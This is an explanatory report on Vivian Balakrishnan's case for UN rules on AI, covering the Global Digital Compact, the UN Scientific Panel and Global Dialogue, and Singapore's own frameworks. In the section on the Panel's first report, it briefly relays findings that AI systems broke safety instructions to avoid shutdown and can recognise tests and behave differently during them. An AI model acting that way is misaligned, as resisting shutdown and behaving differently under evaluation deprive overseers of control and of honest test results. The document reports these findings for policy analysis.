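# Vivian Balakrishnan on the Global Digital Compact and the UN's role in governing AI

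## The Global Digital Compact and the UN's two AI bodies

Vivian Balakrishnan, who trained as an eye surgeon, has been Singapore's foreign minister since 2015. Until 2021 he also ran Smart Nation, the government's programme to digitise public services and everyday transactions. Since 2023 he has argued that the United Nations should be a main forum for international rules on AI.

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. It is non-binding, and the UN has no treaty on AI. The compact led to two new AI bodies, a panel of scientists who assess evidence and an annual meeting where governments and others discuss policy.

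### The Pact and the Compact

Presidents, prime ministers and ministers met at UN headquarters in New York in September 2024 for the Summit of the Future. Its main product was the Pact for the Future, a political declaration covering peace and security, development, technology and UN reform. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted the Pact as a resolution on 22 September. It did so without a vote on the text, after a large majority refused to consider a late Russian amendment. The Global Digital Compact is an annex to the Pact and has the same legal standing.

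That standing is weak, because a General Assembly resolution on a subject like this is a recommendation. No state ratified the Compact, and ignoring it does not in itself break international law. Some passages restate human rights duties, but those bind states through older treaties. Governments also left themselves discretion by agreeing to carry out the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities".

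AI is the subject of the last of the five objectives in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. Member states made four general promises there:

- to assess where AI is heading and promote scientific understanding of it;
- to help national approaches to AI governance work together;
- to build capacity, especially in developing countries;
- to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems.

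States commit in paragraph 56 (as numbered in the ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*) to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Most of the remaining AI paragraphs concern training, data, computing power and money for poorer countries.

The AI section does not require models to be tested before release, set up a licensing scheme or limit what a system may be able to do. The closest the Compact comes to safeguards is in a different part, on misinformation, where states "call on" companies, without obliging them, to build safeguards into model training and to label AI-generated material. States also recognised that the UN has "an important role" in AI governance, but said its work should complement what regional bodies, national governments and others already do.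 Anyone who wants the UN to be a main forum for AI rules can cite the Compact in support, although it does not give the UN the lead.

### From recommendation to resolution

The idea for both bodies came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in the same month as the Compact. The report examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. The count is good evidence that most countries had no seat in these talks, but it doesn't show whether any of the initiatives changed what AI developers do, or whether a wider membership would have.

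The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. It also recommended a policy dialogue twice a year, where governments could voluntarily share details of AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. Its other proposals were an exchange on technical standards, a network of training centres and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

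The Compact provided for the panel and the dialogue but did not set out how they would work. Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations on those details, and on 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), again without a vote.

Both bodies are more limited than the experts had proposed. The Dialogue meets once a year, for no more than two days, alongside another UN conference. Instead of quarterly digests, the Panel writes "thematic briefs" when it thinks they are necessary. The resolution's list of topics omits incident-sharing, although a month later United Nations' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025), a UN news article, still listed it as one of the Dialogue's purposes. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within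 existing resources".

### Choosing the 40 experts

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the Panel's 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres proposed a list, and the Assembly voted on it on 12 February 2026. This time the United States asked for a recorded vote. The count was 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

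The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Yet six months earlier the United States had let the resolution that created both bodies pass without a vote. It did force a vote on a different text at the same meeting, and was the only state to vote no, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Ukraine abstained for a narrower reason. Its delegate supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, citing links to a state-owned bank.

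Two states voted against the Panel, 117 voted in favour, and 72 did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, along with Russia, China and many developing countries. The UN's summary names only the four states that opposed or abstained, so Singapore either voted in favour or did not vote.

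The Panel has a Singaporean member, Leslie Teo. He is a senior director at AI Singapore, a national research programme, and leads its work on SEA-LION, an open-source language model for Southeast Asia. He was previously chief economist of GIC, which manages much of Singapore's reserves. Like every member, he serves in a personal capacity, so his views should not be taken as the government's. He is a different person from Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, who appears below. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Two Americans and two Chinese have seats, the most the resolution allows for any one nationality.

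When the Assembly debated the appointments, one worry was the Panel's independence from governments. Its independence from companies is also a concern, because its members include employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, according to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The resolution does not bar industry staff, but it requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and it allows no company or institution more than two people on the Panel. A panel on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) would probably struggle without people who have worked near such models, but readers of its reports should know who helped write them.

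### What the two bodies may and may not do

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation on AI governance and share good practice |
| Who takes part | 40 experts with three-year terms | All member states, with companies, academics and civil society |
| Output | One summary report a year, plus thematic briefs | A summary by the meeting's two co-chairs |
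| Funding | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations |
| Outside its remit | Prescribing policy, setting rules, military AI | Regulating, enforcing, military AI |

The UN separates three jobs that news coverage often conflates: assessing evidence, discussing policy and making binding rules. The Panel assesses evidence by synthesising existing research; the resolution gives it no laboratory and no right to demand data from an AI company. The Dialogue discusses policy. Neither body makes binding rules, and the United Nations FAQ explicitly rules out a regulatory role for both. Guterres summarised the division as "Science informs, but humans decide" at a public session in February 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026).

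The Advisory Body had compared its two proposals to the climate system, in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews the science and governments meet each year at the UN Climate Change Conference. The comparison holds up fairly well for the scientific reviews but not for the meetings of governments. Governments at the climate conference meet as parties to a treaty, the 1992 framework convention, and have used those meetings to negotiate further binding agreements. The AI Dialogue has no such treaty. In September 2026, Balakrishnan proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards to address this gap.

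One clause of the resolution moves towards negotiation. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must consult governments in order "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These understandings would not be rules, but unlike a co-chairs' summary, they would be agreed among states.

Money is a practical limit on both bodies. In the Panel's first report, its secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic donor, but did not list Singapore. It said the Panel could not have done its work without those it thanked.

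### The Panel's first report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to produce a report for the Dialogue in July. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appears to be the Panel's only substantial publication so far.

The members wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) will follow their instructions. They pointed to laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and to leading models' growing ability to recognise when they are being tested. That ability matters for any future rules that rely on testing, because a model that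 recognises a test may behave differently during it.

The Panel also cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves. This gives small states a reason to want shared assessments, regardless of their views on shared rules.

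The Panel's findings on governance give less support to advocates of new agreements. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can act now on limited evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps find that it is too late to act. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument already in use, from legislation to voluntary company commitments, and found little evidence about how well they work. The risk of acting too late is an argument for moving early, but the lack of evidence on effectiveness makes it hard to know which measures to choose. A UN instrument would also start with little evidence about whether it would work.

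The members also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, alongside the existing summits and standards bodies. This comes close to prescribing policy, which the panel may not do. For that reason, and because the UN hosts the panel, the opinion deserves less weight than the technical findings.

The Panel's report leaves out autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI, a large omission that follows from the Assembly's decision to confine both bodies to civilian AI. The Panel named possible subjects for its next publications, including the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and sectors such as finance and space. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention loss of control over AI agents.

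### Geneva, July 2026

The Global Dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries came, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* put total attendance at more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers. Singapore's speaker was Josephine Teo, its digital minister, not Balakrishnan. There was no text to negotiate, and if all 163 countries were UN member states, 30 members sent no delegation, although GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* described the event as the first time that all 193 member states had convened "to negotiate AI governance".

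What the meeting produced was a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. In the abstract that appears as the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they reported four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries benefit;
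- human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life;
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few, if any, delegations would disagree with any of these. They do not include limits on frontier AI, and the co-chairs described the UN as a "distinctive convening platform", which refers to its role in hosting meetings. Guterres was more ambitious in Geneva. He urged countries to adopt a child safety pledge for AI developers, announced that more than 20 countries backed a network for AI training and cooperation, and promised to give the Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. These were his own initiatives, and the Dialogue had no power to adopt them.

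The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, under co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Member states will review the whole Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Under the 2025 resolution, they may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms.

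## What Balakrishnan said about AI at the UN, 2023 to 2025

Balakrishnan talked about AI in five speeches at UN headquarters between September 2023 and September 2025. Three were national statements in the General Assembly's annual general debate, and the other two were at the Summit of the Future and in the Security Council. He backed the Global Digital Compact by name and called for a UN dialogue on AI, but did not mention the Scientific Panel. His most detailed remarks on AI were about war, which is outside the remit of the Compact and of both AI bodies.

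### A dialogue about war

Balakrishnan gave his national statement, *Building a Future-Proof United Nations and Multilateral System*, on 22 September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. He told the Assembly that AI agents would soon be able to bargain and do business with one another and with people. He said humans would often be unable to tell the difference, and that this had profound implications for societies, politics and economies.

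He spent longer on weapons, arguing that armed forces can deploy and trigger AI-enabled weapons almost instantly, which leaves leaders far less time to decide. He warned that at times no human might take part in the decision to fire, but "we will be on the firing line". A war could then start or escalate without anyone intending it. He said the fear of mutual destruction had restrained both sides during the Cold War, despite "several close shaves", and he thought that AI in conflict had raised the risks "exponentially". He offered no evidence of an exponential increase, and the word is best read as emphasis.

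He concluded from this argument that states "must start an inclusive global dialogue" at the UN. He said they urgently needed to consider "oversight of such systems" and precautions against miscalculation. Weapons were his reason for urgency, but he also called war "just one facet of many", so he was not asking for a dialogue on weapons alone.

In the Global Digital Compact, states limited their commitments to "the non-military domain", and the General Assembly later excluded military AI from the Global Dialogue as well. The Dialogue therefore cannot address the danger that led Balakrishnan to ask for one.

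He was vaguer in 2023 about what the talks should produce, and his speech that year could be read as favouring either voluntary norms or a binding treaty. He was optimistic that the UN could establish "norms" for new technologies, and he thought that its working group on cybersecurity, which Singapore chaired, offered useful lessons for AI. Cybersecurity norms are voluntary. Later in the speech he praised a new, legally binding treaty on marine life in the high seas, and asked states to bring the "same constructive spirit" to AI, among other subjects.

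### Praise for the Compact

Balakrishnan spoke at the Summit of the Future on 23 September 2024, the day after the Assembly adopted the Compact. In the ministry's transcript, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's National Statement* (2024), he said that Singapore would "strongly support" the Pact and its two annexes, and he called the Compact "groundbreaking". His reasons were that digital technologies needed "common rules to unlock [their] transformative potential whilst mitigating the risks" and that more than two-thirds of the UN's development targets could benefit directly from digital innovation.

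Balakrishnan mentioned AI only in reference to a playbook that Singapore and Rwanda had launched for small states. The common rules he wanted were for digital technology in general.

The published versions of the speech differ very little. The text from Singapore's UN mission, *Statement by Minister (FA) Dr Vivian Balakrishnan* (2024), attributes the two-thirds figure to unnamed "estimates". The ministry's transcript and the UN's verbatim record, *6th plenary meeting* (UN General Assembly, 2024), both omit that qualification. Singapore is also listed on the United Nations' *Statements* page for the Summit, and a written statement filed with the UN can be fuller than the speech a minister reads out.

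Balakrishnan had time to mention the Panel and the Dialogue but did not. Each country had five minutes before the microphone cut off, and his speech, at about 340 words, would take less than three at an ordinary pace. The next speaker, Costa Rica's foreign minister, supported the Scientific Panel by name, but Costa Rica had a particular interest in the subject and went on to co-lead the negotiations over the Panel's terms. The French and American foreign ministers also referred to the Compact that afternoon without naming the Panel, so Balakrishnan's omission is weak evidence of what he thought of it.

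Five days later, in his national statement of 28 September, *Transforming the United Nations for Future Generations* (2024), he called the Compact "a significant step forward, offering a pathway to close the digital divide", and said its commitments could speed up progress on the UN's development goals.

Turning to AI, he said the world needed to encourage innovation while installing "global guardrails to protect human safety, human dignity and values". He therefore concluded that "initiating a dialogue on the global governance of AI is imperative". He did not say what the guardrails would be, who would set them or whether they would be binding.

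Balakrishnan praised the Compact for development, access and common digital rules. He argued for AI guardrails separately, and did not present the Compact as a source of them in either speech. This is a fair reading of the Compact, which contains very little on AI safeguards. His support for it is therefore weak evidence that he supports limits on frontier AI, and the "guardrails" passage is better evidence.

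His most direct comment on the Advisory Body's proposals came in the same national statement. He said Singapore welcomed the group's report and would work with all UN members "to further develop these recommendations", but he did not single out any recommendation.

Singapore's warmest endorsement of the Compact came from a delegate who told a UN meeting that the country "wholeheartedly supports" it, in a speech that Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) published that October. The phrase is good evidence of government policy, but it should not be attributed to Balakrishnan.

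### Deterrence without a human opponent

The Security Council opened a debate on AI on 24 September 2025, chaired by South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung. Council members disagreed over whether governance should be centralised or left to national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Singapore is not a council member, but the debate was open to other countries, and Balakrishnan spoke on 25 September.

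In his *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan* (2025), Balakrishnan said lethal autonomous weapons were "no longer potential". He said forces in current wars had to identify and deal with many targets urgently, so they had outsourced the work to AI systems, and human fingers were "often not on the triggers". He named no army, weapon or battle. He had made a similar claim in 2023, also without examples.

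He then argued, for the first time in these speeches, that deterrence and diplomacy had depended for eighty years on the assumption that the other side was "another human intelligence with a brain and a heart". A human opponent has inhibitions, reservations and "an instinctive value for life". If governments outsource strategic decisions to AI systems, their adversaries can no longer count on those restraints. In the worst case, this could affect even mutually assured destruction, the expectation that a nuclear war would destroy both sides.

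Shorter decision times are dangerous even when humans make every decision, because people under pressure make mistakes. The argument about a human opponent, by contrast, applies only if governments hand strategic decisions to machines, and Balakrishnan gave no example of a government that had done so.

One could also object that deterrence needs an opponent who weighs losses against gains, which software can do without feelings. A machine that reliably followed its government's doctrine might even be easier to predict than a frightened leader. But this objection assumes the machine would do what its owners intended, and the Scientific Panel later found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions.

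A false alarm in 1983 also supports Balakrishnan's fear of losing human doubt, though he did not cite the case. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was false. An automated system might have treated the warning as real.

### Three jobs for the Security Council

Balakrishnan told the Council that guardrails for military AI were "vital", and he began with Singapore's own. Its national principles of responsibility, reliability, robustness and safety guide how it develops, tests and deploys military AI. He didn't say whether the principles require a person to approve each strike, an obvious question after his remark about triggers.

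Singapore also takes part in Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of international meetings outside the UN. Balakrishnan backed two texts from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a roadmap on responsible AI and a statement by defence ministers on AI in their sector.

He then suggested three roles for the Security Council:

- to explore using AI in its own work and across the UN, for example in conflict prevention, peacekeeping and humanitarian operations;
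- to hold regular exchanges, like that day's debate, where states could build confidence and share experience;
- to take a broader view of threats to peace, because an AI-related incident could cause misunderstandings between states and lead to escalation or war.

As part of the third role, he said that "we cannot rule out" the Council coordinating responses to such an incident, but he did not describe what coordination would involve. The UN's new arrangements have a related gap, because the Assembly left incident-sharing off the Global Dialogue's list of topics.

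The veto is a serious obstacle because any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can block a substantive decision by the Council. The Council could therefore be unable to act on an incident involving either country. Two days later, in his national statement, *Renewing Our Commitment to Multilateralism in an Era of Turbulence* (2025), Balakrishnan criticised the permanent members' "cynical use of vetoes" and said that it had to be constrained.

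None of the three roles involves making rules for weapons. Balakrishnan asked the Council and the General Assembly to complement each other and to build on discussions of military AI in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. He did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons or for a treaty.

### How firmly he backed each part of the UN system

Balakrishnan spent only four sentences on AI in the national statement of 27 September 2025. He said that it could help with conflict prevention, peacekeeping and humanitarian work, but that it had "downsides and dangers" and required guardrails. He called "early, constructive and inclusive multilateral engagement" essential, repeating a phrase he had used in the Security Council. He did not mention the Compact, or the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, whose terms the Assembly had settled a month earlier.

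In his review of that year's Assembly, he listed AI, climate change and pandemics as issues of the global commons, according to Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore* (2025).

A division of labour between ministers probably explains much of the silence. Baerbock opened the launch meeting of the Global Dialogue at 3 p.m. on 25 September (Baerbock, 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). Singapore's mission gives the same hour for Balakrishnan's speech in the Security Council. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, represented Singapore at the launch.

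Teo (2025) said in *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo* that Singapore "warmly welcomes" the Dialogue, which she referred to by its official title. She was particularly glad that it would include companies, academics and others as well as governments. She also gave the closing remarks at a UN session on science in AI governance in February 2026, published as *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026). Her statements show the Singapore government's position, but they do not fill gaps in the record of what Balakrishnan himself said.

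The table ranks his support from firmest to weakest, using only his own words in the five speeches.

| Part of the UN system | His strongest words | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | "strongly support" (2024) | Firm, and by name |
| A UN dialogue on AI | "imperative" (2024) | Firm on the idea, but he never used the Global Dialogue's official title |
| Advisory Body's report | "welcomes" (2024) | Friendly, with a promise to develop the recommendations |
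| Security Council response to AI incidents | "cannot rule out a role" (2025) | Tentative |
| Scientific Panel | None | Indirect at most |

Balakrishnan's call for a dialogue on AI governance, in the second row, came six days after states had committed in the Compact to starting one. He was almost certainly referring to the same project. But the Assembly had not yet decided how often the Dialogue would meet, who would take part or what it could produce, so he was not endorsing the body in its present form.

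Balakrishnan did not directly endorse the Scientific Panel in any of the five speeches, and no endorsement from the same period has turned up elsewhere. His support has to be inferred. One basis is that he welcomed the Advisory Body's report, which recommended a panel. This is weak evidence, because his welcome would then also count as support for everything else in the report, including a new AI office in the UN Secretariat.

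His support for the Compact is a better basis for inferring that he supports the Panel. States promised in the Compact to establish the Panel, and a minister who strongly supports the text presumably accepts that promise. Balakrishnan supported the agreement that led to the Panel, but he did not endorse the Panel itself in these speeches.

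## Why Singapore wants AI rules made at the UN as well as at home

Balakrishnan makes five points in his case for UN rules on AI: small states need rules because they lack power; AI's risks cross borders; only the UN brings every state together; UN talks can still succeed; and small states need help to take part. He has made these points in different speeches and came closest to combining them in *Opening Address by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan* (2025), a speech mainly about cybersecurity that he gave at a Singapore conference in October 2025.

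### Rules in place of power

Balakrishnan told the General Assembly in 2024 that multilateralism and international law are "an existential necessity" for small states. He pointed to the law of the sea. Singapore's trade is about three times its GDP, and its ships need a right of passage that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the countries that claim the waters.

He was blunter with Singapore's Parliament in February 2026 (*Speeches by MFA Political Office Holders during the Committee Of Supply Debate*, 2026). He said international relations were now "all about raw power" and small countries were not strong enough to protect themselves. Singapore could seek the protection of one dominant power, but he said that would make it a "vassal state".

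Singapore is also exposed to other countries' decisions on AI. In November 2026 the United States was introducing new restrictions and licensing requirements on sales of advanced chips to Singapore, according to CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026). Balakrishnan worries about companies as well. He said in October that boardroom decisions on access and safeguards affect countries far away, as Chee (2026) reported in *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*. He compared the largest technology firms to the British and Dutch East India Companies, but added that he hoped they were not the same.

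Rules do the least to restrain a great power when it has strong reasons to break them. Balakrishnan told Parliament that great powers had "always been selective" about applying the law to themselves, and now felt less need to hide it. A UN agreement on AI safeguards would probably not change American chip controls.

Balakrishnan's argument works better for rules that powerful states follow because they are useful. In 2025 he praised the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, whose common standards make travel and trade safer. Common tests for AI models could be useful in the same way. Singapore also has a commercial interest in them. In his *Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan* (2026) at a summit with South Korea, he said both countries' advantage lay in deploying AI widely, not necessarily in building the largest frontier models.

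### Risks that cross borders

Balakrishnan calls AI an issue of the "global commons", meaning that it crosses borders and no single state can control it. He told security officials in April 2026 that even the major powers could not deal alone with threats from AI (*Opening Address by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, 2026).

Balakrishnan cited a report by CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, which found that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries had risen 89% in a year. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so its figure needs some caution, although he thought it was too low. Whatever the true figure, a cyberattack can cross a border in seconds, and a pathogen designed with AI could also spread between countries.

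It doesn't follow that every state must help write the rules, because the United States and China could do a great deal to limit frontier AI by agreeing between themselves, without the other 191 UN members. Unlike the high seas or the atmosphere, frontier models have owners, and most of those owners answer to one of these two governments. The Scientific Panel estimates that the two countries have 90% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers.

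Balakrishnan argues that a deal between two governments would not last. He told the Assembly in September 2026 that a durable approach must give all states a meaningful stake, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. Two governments also could not easily police every user, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it in any country. Teo (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, noted that these models were catching up with closed ones.

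Some of the AI risks Balakrishnan lists, such as inequality and economic disruption, are mostly domestic. Josephine Teo thought it "unrealistic" to expect AI regulation to fix inequality. In her *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI* (2026), she pointed instead to housing, healthcare and help with changing jobs, which a government can provide without a UN agreement.

### The only forum with every state in it

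Balakrishnan told reporters in an interview carried by Asia News Network that the UN is "the only game in town" because everyone is present. He is right about membership, as the Advisory Body counted 118 countries outside all seven leading AI initiatives. Many developing countries agree. When the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel, Uruguay's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The delegate recalled the bloc's call for international frameworks that guarantee those countries a fair part in AI governance, according to the United Nations meeting summary.

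Small states also make up more than half of the UN General Assembly. The Forum of Small States (FOSS), an informal UN grouping that Singapore co-founded and chairs, has 108 members. If they voted together, they could win any Assembly vote that needs only a simple majority, although such a vote cannot make the United States or China sign a treaty.

Universal membership makes agreement slow. Balakrishnan told Parliament that consensus among the 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) was "very difficult", so Singapore starts with willing partners and lets others join later. An e-commerce agreement began with Singapore, Australia and Japan and now has 72 co-sponsors. The UN has 27 more members than the WTO, and he has not explained why consensus on AI would be easier there.

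The UN's membership also excludes the companies that build frontier models. They can attend the Global Dialogue, but they cannot vote in the General Assembly or become parties to a treaty. In October 2026 Balakrishnan called for "a new compact" between governments, technology companies and the wider international community, which is separate from the Global Digital Compact.

### His evidence that UN talks still work

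Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly in 2025 that "the multilateral system still works", and his two main examples were a treaty on marine life in the high seas and a working group on cybersecurity. Singaporean diplomats led both, Rena Lee as president of the treaty talks and Burhan Gafoor as chair of the working group.

| | High seas treaty | Cybersecurity working group |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Nearly two decades of talks, then 31 months to enter into force | 2021 to July 2025 |
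| Result | Rules to conserve marine life beyond national waters | Norms for state behaviour, and a permanent UN forum |
| Legally binding? | Yes, for states that join | No |
| United States | Signed in 2023, has not ratified | Joined the consensus |
| China | Party to the treaty | Joined the consensus |

The BBNJ Agreement is the better precedent for binding rules. Governments adopted it in June 2023, and it reached the required 60 ratifications in September 2025. It had 83 parties when it took effect on 17 January 2026, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*. The National Law Review reported in March that its funding, staffing and procedures were still being worked out. At that pace, an AI treaty would take effect in the late 2040s, while ChatGPT has existed for only four years.

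The working group was quicker, and its results were practical. States agreed on eight measures to build confidence between governments, and on a directory of contacts that serves as a hotline for urgent cyber incidents. A similar hotline could work for AI incidents. But the norms are voluntary, and state-backed hacking has continued. In a statement to the Assembly's disarmament committee later in 2025, the United States still complained of "malicious state-sponsored cyber activity".

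Balakrishnan chose successful precedents, but the closest precedent in AI itself is a failure. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, and he acknowledged in his April 2026 address that there was still no global political consensus on rules for them.

### The American objection

On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in a Security Council debate that the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control" on AI or to govern it globally, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Balakrishnan spoke in the same debate the next day. In its statement to the disarmament committee, the United States called attempts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said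 that governance must respect national sovereignty.

The Trump administration sees governance by an international body as an obstacle to innovation, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS adds that the previous administration led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, and that China has consistently favoured a role for international bodies.

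In August 2025, Balakrishnan said that for 80 years the world had been "an orchestra with a conductor – America", according to the *Transcript of Keynote Dialogue at the Singapore Institute of International Affairs* (2025). In his national statement the next month, he told the UN General Assembly that the "primary underwriters" of the old order had become "less willing to provide public goods". He didn't name them in the speech, but later told reporters that he meant the United States. By April 2026 he was saying that rivalry and mistrust had left the world "unable to come together" on guardrails for new technologies, most evidently AI.

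These remarks are in tension with his claim that UN talks still work. If the strongest state will not support the system, Singapore will need rules more as the system declines, but will also find them harder to get.

Balakrishnan could reply that the United States joined the consensus on cybersecurity in July 2025, under the same president and only two months before Kratsios spoke. An administration that rejects "centralized control" might still accept a hotline, shared tests or voluntary norms. American policy has also changed once since 2024 and could change again.

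Singapore could also apply its trade strategy and begin without Washington, as the parties to the high seas treaty did. That would work for rules on selling or using a model, which the participating countries could apply in their own markets, including to American models. It would do much less to limit how companies develop frontier AI, because the United States, which has most of the computing power, would be outside the agreement.

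### Help for countries with small delegations

Speaking about cybersecurity in October 2025, Balakrishnan said that recognising the UN's role was "essential but not sufficient", because the countries most at risk are the least equipped to respond. One poorly defended network can expose others. A similar problem arises in AI negotiations, where a seat is of little use to a government that cannot judge the proposals.

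Singapore offers several kinds of help:

- The UN-Singapore Cyber Fellowship trained 140 people from 97 countries between 2022 and October 2025.
- "FOSS for Good", which he announced in 2024, offers small states training on digital subjects, including leadership and governance in the age of AI.
- The AI Playbook for Small States collects their experience of putting AI policies into practice. Singapore's media and technology regulator wrote it with Rwanda's technology ministry, after consulting members of Digital FOSS, the Forum's digital programme.
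- A fellowship brings UN ambassadors from small states to Singapore. The 15th visit was in March 2026, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The scale is modest, with the cyber fellowship averaging fewer than two people per country. A playbook can help a ministry draft an AI strategy, but it won't enable officials to judge whether a frontier model is safe, and the Scientific Panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess one.

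Singapore benefits as well. Balakrishnan told Parliament that he invites foreign counterparts to send their people to study what Singapore has done, including its mistakes, and called this a way to "exercise thought leadership". Officials who train in Singapore may take its frameworks home with them.

### What Singapore requires at home

Those frameworks are mostly voluntary. The Model AI Governance Framework of 2019 advises organisations on the ethical and management questions of deploying AI, and includes a self-assessment guide. The government later updated it for generative AI and, by July 2026, had also published guidelines on AI agents.

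AI Verify is a set of tools that organisations use to test their own AI systems. An organisation runs standard technical tests, answers questions about its processes, and compares the results with internationally accepted principles such as transparency and fairness. The tests can show that a system performs worse than its developer believed, but they are voluntary, so a developer who doesn't want to know can skip them. In 2025 the government started a pilot to match companies with outside testers, which partly addresses concerns about firms checking their own work.

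Binding law covers narrower subjects. A 2024 act, for instance, bans realistic deepfakes of candidates during elections. The government has recently moved towards firmer rules:

- In September 2026 Teo raised the idea of AI safety regulation, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026).
- In October the government was considering tighter controls on risky applications, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).
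- In November Jasmin Lau, a junior minister in Teo's ministry, told Parliament that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards for AI agents with industry, regulators and international partners, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?' Singapore working on safeguards as adoption grows* (2026).

In September 2026 Balakrishnan asked the Assembly for rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on autonomous systems. That is more than Singapore requires at home, where there still appears to be no law that makes developers test a frontier model before release. One likely reason is that a small market acting alone risks losing investment or access to models, while a common rule would bind its competitors too. More than 60 firms, including Google and Microsoft, have set up AI centres in Singapore.

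For the same reason, the government tries to match its standards to other countries'. In 2023 Singapore and the United States published a "crosswalk" between AI Verify and the American framework for managing AI risk. It shows which parts of the two correspond, so a company that follows both can avoid repeating some of the work. Singapore has also helped produce a guide for ASEAN, and in 2024 it held talks with China that covered AI safety and governance.

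### Taking national tools to the UN

Singapore offered its own tools as models early in the negotiations over the Global Digital Compact. On 25 May 2023 its delegate made three proposals, set out in Wong (2023), in *Intervention by First Secretary Matthew Wong of Singapore*:

- The Compact should encourage AI projects that serve development, such as Singapore's system for detecting eye disease.
- UN agencies should work with governments and others on free tools for managing AI risks, and could use the Model Framework and AI Verify as a starting point.
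- The Compact should support secure ways to share data across borders, so that small and developing countries have the data that AI needs.

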